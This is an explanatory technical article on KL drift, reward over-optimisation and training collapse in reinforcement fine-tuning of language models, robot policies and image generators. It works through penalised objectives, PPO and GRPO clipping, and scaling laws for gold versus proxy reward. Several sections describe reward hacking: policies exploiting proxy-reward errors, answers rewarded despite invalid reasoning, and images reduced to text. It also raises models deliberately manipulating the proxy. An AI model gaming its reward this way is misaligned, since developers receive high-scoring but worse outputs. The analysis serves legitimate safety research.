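# KL drift and over-optimisation in reinforcement fine-tuning of language and robot policies

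## What are a policy, a reference policy and the divergence between them?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a way to improve a model that already works. The model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that can already predict text and follow instructions, and increasingly to robots. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits with the success of ChatGPT's release.

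The model being trained is usually called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible output, such as the next token (a word or piece of a word) for a language model or the next action (say, a small movement of the gripper) for a robot. Before reinforcement learning begins, engineers usually make a copy, called the reference policy, that stays fixed while the original changes. KL divergence measures how much the two policies' output probabilities differ, and KL drift is the growth of this divergence during training. People monitor drift because it can accompany two failures, in which the policy learns to exploit errors in its reward or training breaks down.

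### One round of training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 144,000 maths questions. The model is the policy, and it writes 64 answers to each question. Each complete answer is a rollout. A separate model scores all 64, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage, which is positive for answers that scored above average and negative for those below. A gradient step then makes the tokens in the better answers more probable and those in the worse answers less so. The updated policy writes new answers, and the process repeats. In the simplest version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so an unnecessary sentence in a good answer also becomes more probable.

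The method works the same way for robots. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If the instruction is to put a green container in a bowl, the robot makes eight attempts, or rollouts, and each earns 1 if the container ends up in the bowl and 0 if it doesn't. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happened with the task "close the microwave", which the starting policy never completed, and the success rate was still zero after ordinary training.

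### Where the reward comes from

Rewards come from three main sources. The first is a learned reward model. Annotators pick the better of two responses, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The second is an automatic verifier, a program that checks the output. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard verifier for maths, which extracts the boxed final answer and compares it with the known solution. The third, often used for robots, is a success signal, which comes from a simulator that tracks every object's position or from some judgement of a physical robot's attempt. Robots can also have learned rewards. For example, Xu and colleagues compared their method with a model that grades an episode's progress towards the instruction.

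The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, whatever its source. It stands in for the gold reward, the measure of true quality that the developers care about. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the gold reward as something training never observes, which is realistic but makes the gap between the two hard to study. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on those labels, so they could compute the gold score at any time. The "gold" score in such experiments is therefore a larger model's score rather than a human judgement.

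A verifier leaves less room for error than a learned reward model, but it can still be a proxy. For example, a verifier that checks only the boxed answer gives full reward to a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning.

### KL divergence and its two directions

The KL divergence from the current policy π to the reference policy π_ref is an average log-ratio:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], over outputs y sampled from π

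KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Swapping the policies changes the value, so the divergence isn't a distance in the everyday sense. The version above, which averages over samples from the current policy, is called reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over samples from the reference policy.

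To compare reverse and forward KL, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. Training then raises the policy's probability of A to 0.999. Reverse KL is now 0.69 nats and can barely rise further, even if B's probability falls to zero. Forward KL is already 2.76 nats and grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero. If instead the reference gives A 0.999 and B 0.001, and the policy moves to an even split, reverse KL is 2.76 nats and forward KL is 0.69. Reverse KL therefore penalises the policy lightly for abandoning answers that were likely under the reference and heavily for adopting answers that were unlikely under it, while forward KL does the opposite.

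Almost everyone penalises reverse KL, partly because it is convenient to estimate from rollouts, which are already samples from the current policy. Shah and colleagues add that reverse KL lets the policy concentrate on a narrow set of high-reward outputs, whereas forward KL keeps probability spread over everything the reference could produce, so the policy performs somewhat worse. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during language-model training and found that a stronger penalty reduced reverse KL drastically, while forward KL fell much more slowly. The policy was still dropping lines of reasoning that the reference had, a drawback of concentration that reverse KL barely reflected.

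*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that a reverse KL penalty confines the policy to outputs the reference could already produce, because reverse KL is infinite if the policy gives positive probability to any output that has zero probability under the reference. This is mathematically correct but probably overstates the practical problem. Language models normally give every token some probability, so the penalty strongly discourages outputs that are very unlikely under the reference but doesn't rule them out.

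### From tokens to whole responses, and to robot actions

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the KL of the whole response therefore breaks up too:

KL(response) = expected sum, over positions t, of KL(next-token distributions at t)

This is the chain rule. The expectation is over prefixes that the current policy writes, so disagreement counts only at those prefixes. Because the per-token terms add up, a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response. Even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. For comparison, always keeping the highest-scoring of 60,000 sampled responses also gives about 10 nats, by a formula that Gao and colleagues use.

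For a robot episode, the sum is over actions. The physics of the scene also affects the episode's probability, but it is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the ratio.

Some robot policies choose from a discrete list of actions, and then the arithmetic is the same as for tokens. Others output a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over a continuous movement. If the policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has mean m and standard deviation s, then for one dimension of movement:

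KL = ln(s/σ) + [σ² + (μ − m)²] / (2s²) − ½

With several independent dimensions, one adds up the terms. When the two standard deviations are equal, only (μ − m)²/(2s²) survives. A shift of one centimetre in the average movement then costs half a nat if the standard deviation is one centimetre, and 50 nats if it is one millimetre. The same physical change can look tiny or enormous depending on how much randomness the policy had to begin with. (Policies that generate actions by diffusion or flow matching offer no formula this simple.)

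### The penalised objective

The standard way to restrain drift is to charge for it:

maximise E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the proxy reward and β sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence. At β = 0.04, a response-level KL of 10 nats subtracts 0.4 from the objective, which is a lot when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the classic RLHF setup, as described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score is applied once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is applied to each token as β times that token's log-ratio. The exact KL over all possible responses is infeasible to compute, so implementations estimate it from the sampled tokens.

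The same β can have different effects in different setups. *DeepSeekMath* also used 0.04, but its objective averages over the tokens in a response instead of summing them, so the same coefficient penalises a long answer far less. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) lists several recent recipes for verifiable tasks that drop the penalty, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. It also notes that, with the penalty, the ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of r/β.

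### PPO, GRPO and what clipping limits

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round, a snapshot of the policy, π_old, collects rollouts, and the algorithm takes several gradient steps on them. Reusing the rollouts is efficient but risky, because they come from π_old and the policy being trained, π, moves away from it with every step. PPO therefore computes the ratio ρ = π/π_old for each token or action, which starts at 1, and maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewrites this as a one-sided switch that turns off a token's gradient when its advantage is positive and its ratio is already above 1.2, or when its advantage is negative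 and its ratio is already below 0.8. The switch never blocks updates that move the policy back towards π_old. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training with no clipping or other restraint averaged −0.39. PPO also trains a second network, the value function, which predicts the reward from each point onwards and provides the baseline for the advantage.

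*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which keeps the ratio and the clip but drops the value function. The value function is typically a network about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only score comes at the last token. GRPO instead uses the group average as its baseline, as in the examples of the 64 answers and the eight robot attempts above. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, which the gradient step minimises.

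Neither algorithm's clip involves the reference policy. At the end of each round, π_old becomes a copy of the current policy and every ratio returns to 1, so the clip then limits change only from that copy. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.001 and gains 20 per cent each round, just within the clip. After 37 rounds its probability is 0.85. If all other tokens are treated as one, the step-to-step KL (the divergence between the policies before and after an update) never exceeds about 0.06 nats, but the KL from the reference at that position reaches about 5.5 nats. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction for PPO, which limits change from a recent policy rather than the initial one. This slows the growth of KL from the initial policy but does not cap it.

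The clip is a loose limit even on single steps. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) found that PPO restrains the policy somewhat but does not strictly keep the ratio within its range. The ratio can also be a poor measure of how much the distribution changes. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the clip is too hard on rare tokens and too soft on common ones, and *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives numbers. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, far outside the range, but the distribution shifts by only about 0.004 nats, again lumping the other tokens together. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which the clip allows, but the shift is about 0.43 nats, more than a hundred times as large.

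To save time, many systems generate rollouts with a policy that is several updates old, and the size of that lag is called the staleness. Some recipes also replace the reference policy with the current policy partway through training, as the iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does. This resets the measured KL to zero, even though the policy is still as far from the original reference as it was before.

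### Over-optimisation and collapse

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. The policy is over-optimised after that peak, where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward, following the definition that Aouad and colleagues use. A gap between the two rewards is not enough to count as over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were just the gold reward plus well-behaved random noise, the gold reward would lag behind the proxy but keep rising. An ordinary training log contains only the proxy reward, so researchers cannot tell from it whether a run has passed its peak.

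*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in the average verifier reward on training rollouts, with falling validation accuracy as supporting evidence. The rewards were simple right-or-wrong checks, and the combination of staleness and learning rate determined whether a run collapsed. The policy lost its ability to earn the reward it had been earning, even without a flaw in the reward to exploit.

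A run can over-optimise a learned reward for thousands of steps without its training reward ever falling, and a run with a flawless verifier can still collapse suddenly. The two failures are easy to confuse because both can follow a long rise in reward and leave the model worse than it was before training.

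## Why does the divergence grow during training?

Training starts at the reference policy, where the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient there is also zero, so a small change to the policy adds almost no KL. The expected reward usually does have a gradient, because nobody has yet optimised the policy for it. The first updates therefore move the policy away from the reference whatever the value of β. The penalty matters later, because its gradient grows with distance from the reference until it balances the reward gradient, at a point that can be calculated exactly.

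### The optimum of the penalised objective

Take a single prompt. Both terms of the penalised objective are averages over outputs y from the policy π, so the reward can go inside the logarithm of the KL term:

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. It makes the probabilities in π* add up to one and doesn't depend on π. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence from π to π*, which is zero only when π equals π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the result was already known in control research.

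The policy π* is an exponential tilt of the reference: each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Its divergence from the reference follows directly. Since log(π*/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z, averaging over π* gives

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = E[r]/β − log Z

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the tilt multiplies the probabilities by 1, e and e², so Z is about 2.15. The expected reward under π* is 1.06, log Z is 0.77, and the KL is about 0.30 nats.

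| β | Probabilities of the three answers | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the reference itself) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The KL reaches its ceiling in the last row, where the policy always gives the best answer. The reference gave that answer a probability of 0.1, so the ceiling is log 10, or about 2.30 nats. In general, the ceiling is minus the logarithm of the reference's total probability for all top-scoring outputs, and it depends heavily on the kind of reward. If a verifier accepts any correct answer and the reference is right a quarter of the time, a policy can be right every time with a KL of log 4, or 1.39 nats. A learned reward model gives slightly different scores to almost all responses, so a single response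 may score highest. If that response has 200 tokens and the reference gives each a probability of 0.6, the ceiling is about 102 nats.

Korbak and colleagues stress that unpenalised training has this concentrated optimum even when the reward is perfect and exploration is complete, because expected reward is highest when the policy produces only the highest-reward outputs.

Real runs often stop well short of π*. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001, and the KL typically stayed below 100 nats. The penalty therefore typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and the paper says it may have been unnecessary. At the optimum for that coefficient, one extra point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by e^1000, so training cannot have come close to it. When a run stops that far from the optimum,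 the final KL depends mostly on how fast the policy moved and for how long.

### Steady movement and random walks

For a small change δ in the parameters, KL divergence is approximately quadratic:

KL ≈ ½·δᵀFδ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each parameter. Doubling the displacement quadruples the KL. For a Gaussian robot policy with a fixed spread, KL is exactly quadratic in the shift of the average action. KL is also exactly quadratic for the diffusion policy in *CriticHack* (2026), which turns random noise into an action in five Gaussian steps. The KL for one decision is the sum of the squared shifts in the five means, divided by 2σ², where σ is the spread of each step.

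Suppose each update alone would produce a KL of κ. If N updates all point in the same direction, the displacement is N times as long and the KL is N²κ. If they point in independent random directions, they partly cancel, and the KL is only Nκ on average. With κ = 0.00001 and 1,000 updates, the KL is 10 nats in the first case and 0.01 nats in the second.

Actual updates combine a steady part and noise, so the total KL after N updates is roughly aN² + bN, where a comes from the steady part and b from the noise. Even if the noise contributes 100 times as much KL to a single update, the steady part has contributed as much in total after 100 updates. A fixed KL target for each update, which *CriticHack* used to set its learning rate, therefore controls how far the policy moves in each update but not whether successive updates move it in the same direction.

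Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grew approximately quadratically with the number of steps, as it would if the policy kept moving in one direction. With larger penalties it levelled off. *Helpful and Harmless* reports that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, which is expected if reward is linear in the policy's displacement and KL is quadratic in it. The paper takes this as a sign that most of the training stayed within the range where that approximation holds. This is compatible with a KL of tens of nats, because over a response of several hundred tokens that is a fraction of a nat per token.

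Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to the path of each weight during training with verifiable rewards. In their main run, over 70 per cent of the weights had an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) above 0.7, with most values near 0.8. The log-probabilities of individual tokens also moved almost linearly. For example, "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "alternatively" became less likely. The pattern held across 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A random walk with no trend gives an R² of about 0.44 on average, so 0.8 is weaker evidence of a steady trend than it may seem, but it is still well above that baseline and above the roughly 0.4 found for supervised fine-tuning of the same model.

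Wang and colleagues argue that the noise itself helps to straighten the path. A reward for the final answer gives the same credit to every token, including mistakes that the model later corrected. Across many answers, the gradients for rare patterns mostly cancel, leaving a push towards patterns that successful answers often share. To test this, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning, and the median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again.

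Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found something similar by decomposing the total change in each weight matrix. The largest component, a rank-1 matrix, recovered about 99 per cent of the reasoning performance on average, and it too evolved almost linearly. Some parts of the network followed irregular paths, which they suggest may be due more to noisy gradients than to the reward. They scaled the rank-1 component up to the size of the full update before testing it, so the result is mainly about the update's direction and does not show that the policy could have earned the same reward with far less drift.

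There is less evidence for robots. *π_RL* (2025) reports that a KL metric rose steadily as a VLA was trained on LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark of long manipulation tasks, but "steadily" could describe either linear or quadratic growth.

Quadratic growth cannot last forever. A penalty pulls the policy back harder as it moves away, and without one the reward signal may run out. When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO gives them all zero advantage, so a policy that has mastered its prompts stops learning from them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled this with a perfect verifier in *Rate or Fate?* and found that the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time.

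### How much of the drift does the reward require?

The tilted policy π* has the lowest KL of any policy with the same expected reward, because a policy with a lower KL would score higher on the penalised objective, which π* maximises. We can therefore define the necessary drift as the KL of the tilted policy that has the same expected reward as the trained policy, and the surplus as any KL the trained policy has beyond that.

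With right-or-wrong rewards the two parts separate neatly. If the success rate is p under the reference and q under the trained policy, then

KL = [q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))] + q·KL(among right answers) + (1 − q)·KL(among wrong answers)

The bracketed term is the drift needed to raise the success rate. The other two terms measure how far the policy has shifted probability among answers that receive the same reward. If the success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.95, the bracketed term is 1.13 nats. If the reference spread its correct answers evenly over ten solutions and the trained policy uses only one of them, the second term adds 2.19 nats. In that case, about two-thirds of the drift did not increase the reward.

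Comparisons between methods suggest that policies often drift further than they need to. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest score. They point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without improving the proxy or gold score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compared ordinary RLHF with a method that gives denser feedback than one score at the end of the response. The denser version earned more reward at almost every level of KL. The ordinary version also moved too far from the reference and then partly returned, which suggests that some of its drift was unnecessary.

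Some of the surplus comes from chance. Each update uses a limited batch of rollouts, in which one correct solution may happen to appear more often than another. In the model of *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO does not favour any one of several equally correct solutions, so nothing corrects this imbalance. The proportions drift randomly until the policy settles on one or a few solutions, much as a gene variant can take over a small population without being advantageous. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves it.

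Rad and colleagues reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, the policy converges on whichever correct solution was most likely at the start, even without sampling noise, because the policy produces that solution more often and so reinforces it more often. The two models differ in how an update changes the policy's probabilities, and it is unclear which is closer to a real language model. A larger batch should slow the loss of alternatives in the first model but make little difference in the second.

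Whatever its cause, the loss of alternatives occurs in practice. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews several studies in which fine-tuning improved the chance that one answer was right but could reduce the chance that at least one of many was right. In theory a KL penalty should prevent this, because the optimal policy scales the reference probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. But the same paper cites work showing that training with the penalty can still amplify imbalances among correct answers. Training may favour some correct answers on the way to the optimum, or may never reach it.

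### When the reference moves too

So far the reference has stayed fixed. Some methods replace it as they go, and then the penalty no longer limits the total drift. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, derive the consequence, which they call accumulated tilting. Suppose that each epoch (here, a stretch of training with one fixed reference) reaches its penalised optimum, and that the resulting policy becomes the next reference. The first epoch multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and so on. After K epochs,

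π_K ∝ π_0·exp(K·r/β)

where π_0 is the original reference. This is the optimum for a single run with coefficient β/K. Ten epochs at β = 1 therefore end where one run at β = 0.1 would, and as K grows the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs, as if there were no penalty at all.

Here is the three-answer example again, with β = 1 and a new reference after every epoch:

| Epoch | KL from that epoch's reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Probability of the top-scoring answer |
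|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.02 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.18 | 0.98 |

The KL from the current reference shrinks towards zero. Its five values add up to only 0.70 nats, while the KL from the original reference reaches 2.18 nats.

The derivation assumes that each epoch reaches the optimum and that the reward stays the same. Real epochs usually stop earlier, which slows the accumulation, and many algorithms, including the one that Zhu and colleagues propose, rescale rewards by their spread within each group. Many methods also move the reference only part of the way towards the current policy, using an exponential moving average of the weights, instead of replacing it outright. Zhu and colleagues note that this slows the tilt without stopping it. If the policy moves steadily and the reference closes a tenth of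 the gap after each update, the reference ends up nine updates behind. The KL between them then levels off, while the policy's KL from the original continues to grow quadratically.

Iterative GRPO is not the only language-model method with a moving reference. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the first round used a supervised model as its reference, and the second round used the model that the first had produced. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) went further in experiments that trained models from scratch, and penalised divergence from the policy that had just generated the rollouts. The penalty was useful there: without it, GRPO's error rose during training when the only reward came at the end. But it stabilised the individual updates and put no limit on the total distance. (Some methods reset the reference deliberately, as a remedy for other problems.)

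The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generation. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, with a reward for rendering legible text. When the reference followed the policy quickly, the reward rose sooner, but the divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The images became plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well on the reward but left out the rest of the scene.

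Their comparison with DiffusionNFT, an earlier method that uses a moving reference, suggests the same thing. DiffusionNFT raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.97, but on a separate set of prompts its score from ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, fell from 0.87 to −0.81. The new method, which adds a penalty towards the fixed pretrained model, reached 0.92 on text and kept the preference score at 0.87. It also changed the training loss and the way it sampled images, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. A more direct test added the fixed penalty to DiffusionNFT itself, which reduced the blank backgrounds while keeping the reward high. None of these experiments tests whether the exponent grows in proportion to K, but they support the broader claim that a reference that follows the policy too closely stops restraining it.

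*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found a related narrowing in flow-based image models, a family that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5, when regularisation pulled the model only towards the previous policy. Repeated updates concentrated the images in a small high-reward region, and their diversity fell. The policy's entropy, a common measure of output diversity, stayed constant because the fixed noise schedule determines it in these models.

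## How does true performance change as the divergence grows?

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how true performance changes with divergence in 2022, and most later work builds on their curves. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They set aside a tenth of these for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, because a penalty had made no measurable difference to the gold reward at a given KL. They shifted the gold reward so that the initial policy averages zero, and scaled the scores to a variance of one.

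### Two laws for the gold reward

For small changes KL behaves like a squared distance, so they worked with its square root, d = √KL. Two simple formulas then described the gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients whose values differ for each method and proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it later. This β is different from the weight of a KL penalty, which is also written β.

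Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small divergences. Versions with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

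To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative, α − β·log d − β, to zero:

d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is R(d*) = β·d*

The gain returns to zero when log d = α/β, which is at d = e·d*. Since KL is d², this happens at e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, d* is 4.48, so the gold reward peaks at a KL of 20 nats, 1.79 standard deviations above its starting value, and returns to that value at 148 nats. After that, the policy is worse than it was before training.

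The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at four times the peak's KL. Because the coefficients only stretch the curves, each law gives the same proportions for every proxy:

| KL, relative to the peak's KL | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
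| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | −195% |

If the law holds, a run that stops anywhere between half and twice the ideal KL keeps more than 90 per cent of the available gain. Runs that stop outside that range lose more. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d is roughly proportional to steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would then keep 61 per cent of its gain at step 2,000 and none of it by about step 2,700.

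These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much less smooth. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked highest among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy preferred by a wide margin but which had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

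### Why does reinforcement learning use more KL than best-of-n?

Best-of-n never changes the model, but sampling n responses and keeping one is itself a policy, and it has a KL divergence from the reference. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case for intuition. If someone keeps drawing samples until one falls in a chosen set, the KL is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Accepting only the top 1 per cent of responses therefore costs log 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-n is a slightly softer kind of selection:

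KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that score below a given response. Under the reference, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because all the other samples must score lower than the winner. The log-ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The average of log u for the winning response is −1/n, so the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio under best-of-n, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

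Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n KL formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a prompt has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is usually the case for long free-form answers but not for multiple choice.

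In Gao and colleagues' runs, reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-n both to reach peak true performance and to decline from it. Best-of-n's KL grows only with the logarithm of n, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds just 4 nats. It also uses little KL because it chooses among finished responses and changes only how often the high-scoring ones appear. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) showed that its output distribution asymptotically approaches the tilted policy from the previous section, which solves the KL-constrained problem. Best-of-n therefore drifts almost no further than its gain in reward requires. In reinforcement learning, each gradient step changes weights that every prompt shares and starts where the last step ended, so changes unrelated to the reward can accumulate.

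A KL divergence of 10 nats can be extreme selection under best-of-n but fairly mild optimisation under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold reward.

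Best-of-n is also efficient only at raising the reward it selects on. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the real effectiveness of best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the proxy reward.

### What moves the peak?

Larger proxies helped. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every proxy and let only β fall with size. A small fall in β has a large effect because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

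More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not change it. There was also weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, however they reached that loss. The coefficients did not follow a simple formula as the amount of data changed.

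Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also about the same, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, both small by today's standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down if models become capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

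They also used the law to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy during training. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gain rises by β·d·log k. For the example at its peak, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to 4.28. I would not take that number literally when planning a run, because adding rounds shortens the distance covered by each one, so the formula relies more on the law near d = 0, where its slope is known to be wrong.

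### Why does the gold reward fall short, and why does it fall?

Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Its mildest form, regressional Goodhart, needs nothing more than noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z. A response with a very high proxy score probably has a high gold reward, but it probably also had a lucky error. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score s is

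E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the gold reward and the error have equal variance, the ratio is one half, and a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average only 2 points better. The gain is smaller than the proxy suggests. But the ratio is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold reward, and this kind of error can never produce a decline. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for small bounded errors. (Heavy-tailed errors fall outside both cases, and they matter for KL penalties.)

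Gao and colleagues expect that the decline comes mostly from extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes responses outside the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, suppose longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and the policy eventually writes answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length is useless or harmful. On this reading, regressional Goodhart lowers α, extremal Goodhart accounts for most of β, and larger proxies have a smaller β because they generalise better.

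An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a peak in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses correctly, so best-of-n still picks the response with the highest gold reward. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possibilities as selection gets stronger: the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They present a theorem that it changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too general, because a true reward that goes up and down repeatedly as the proxy score increases can produce several changes of direction. The claim holds when the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score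 increases.

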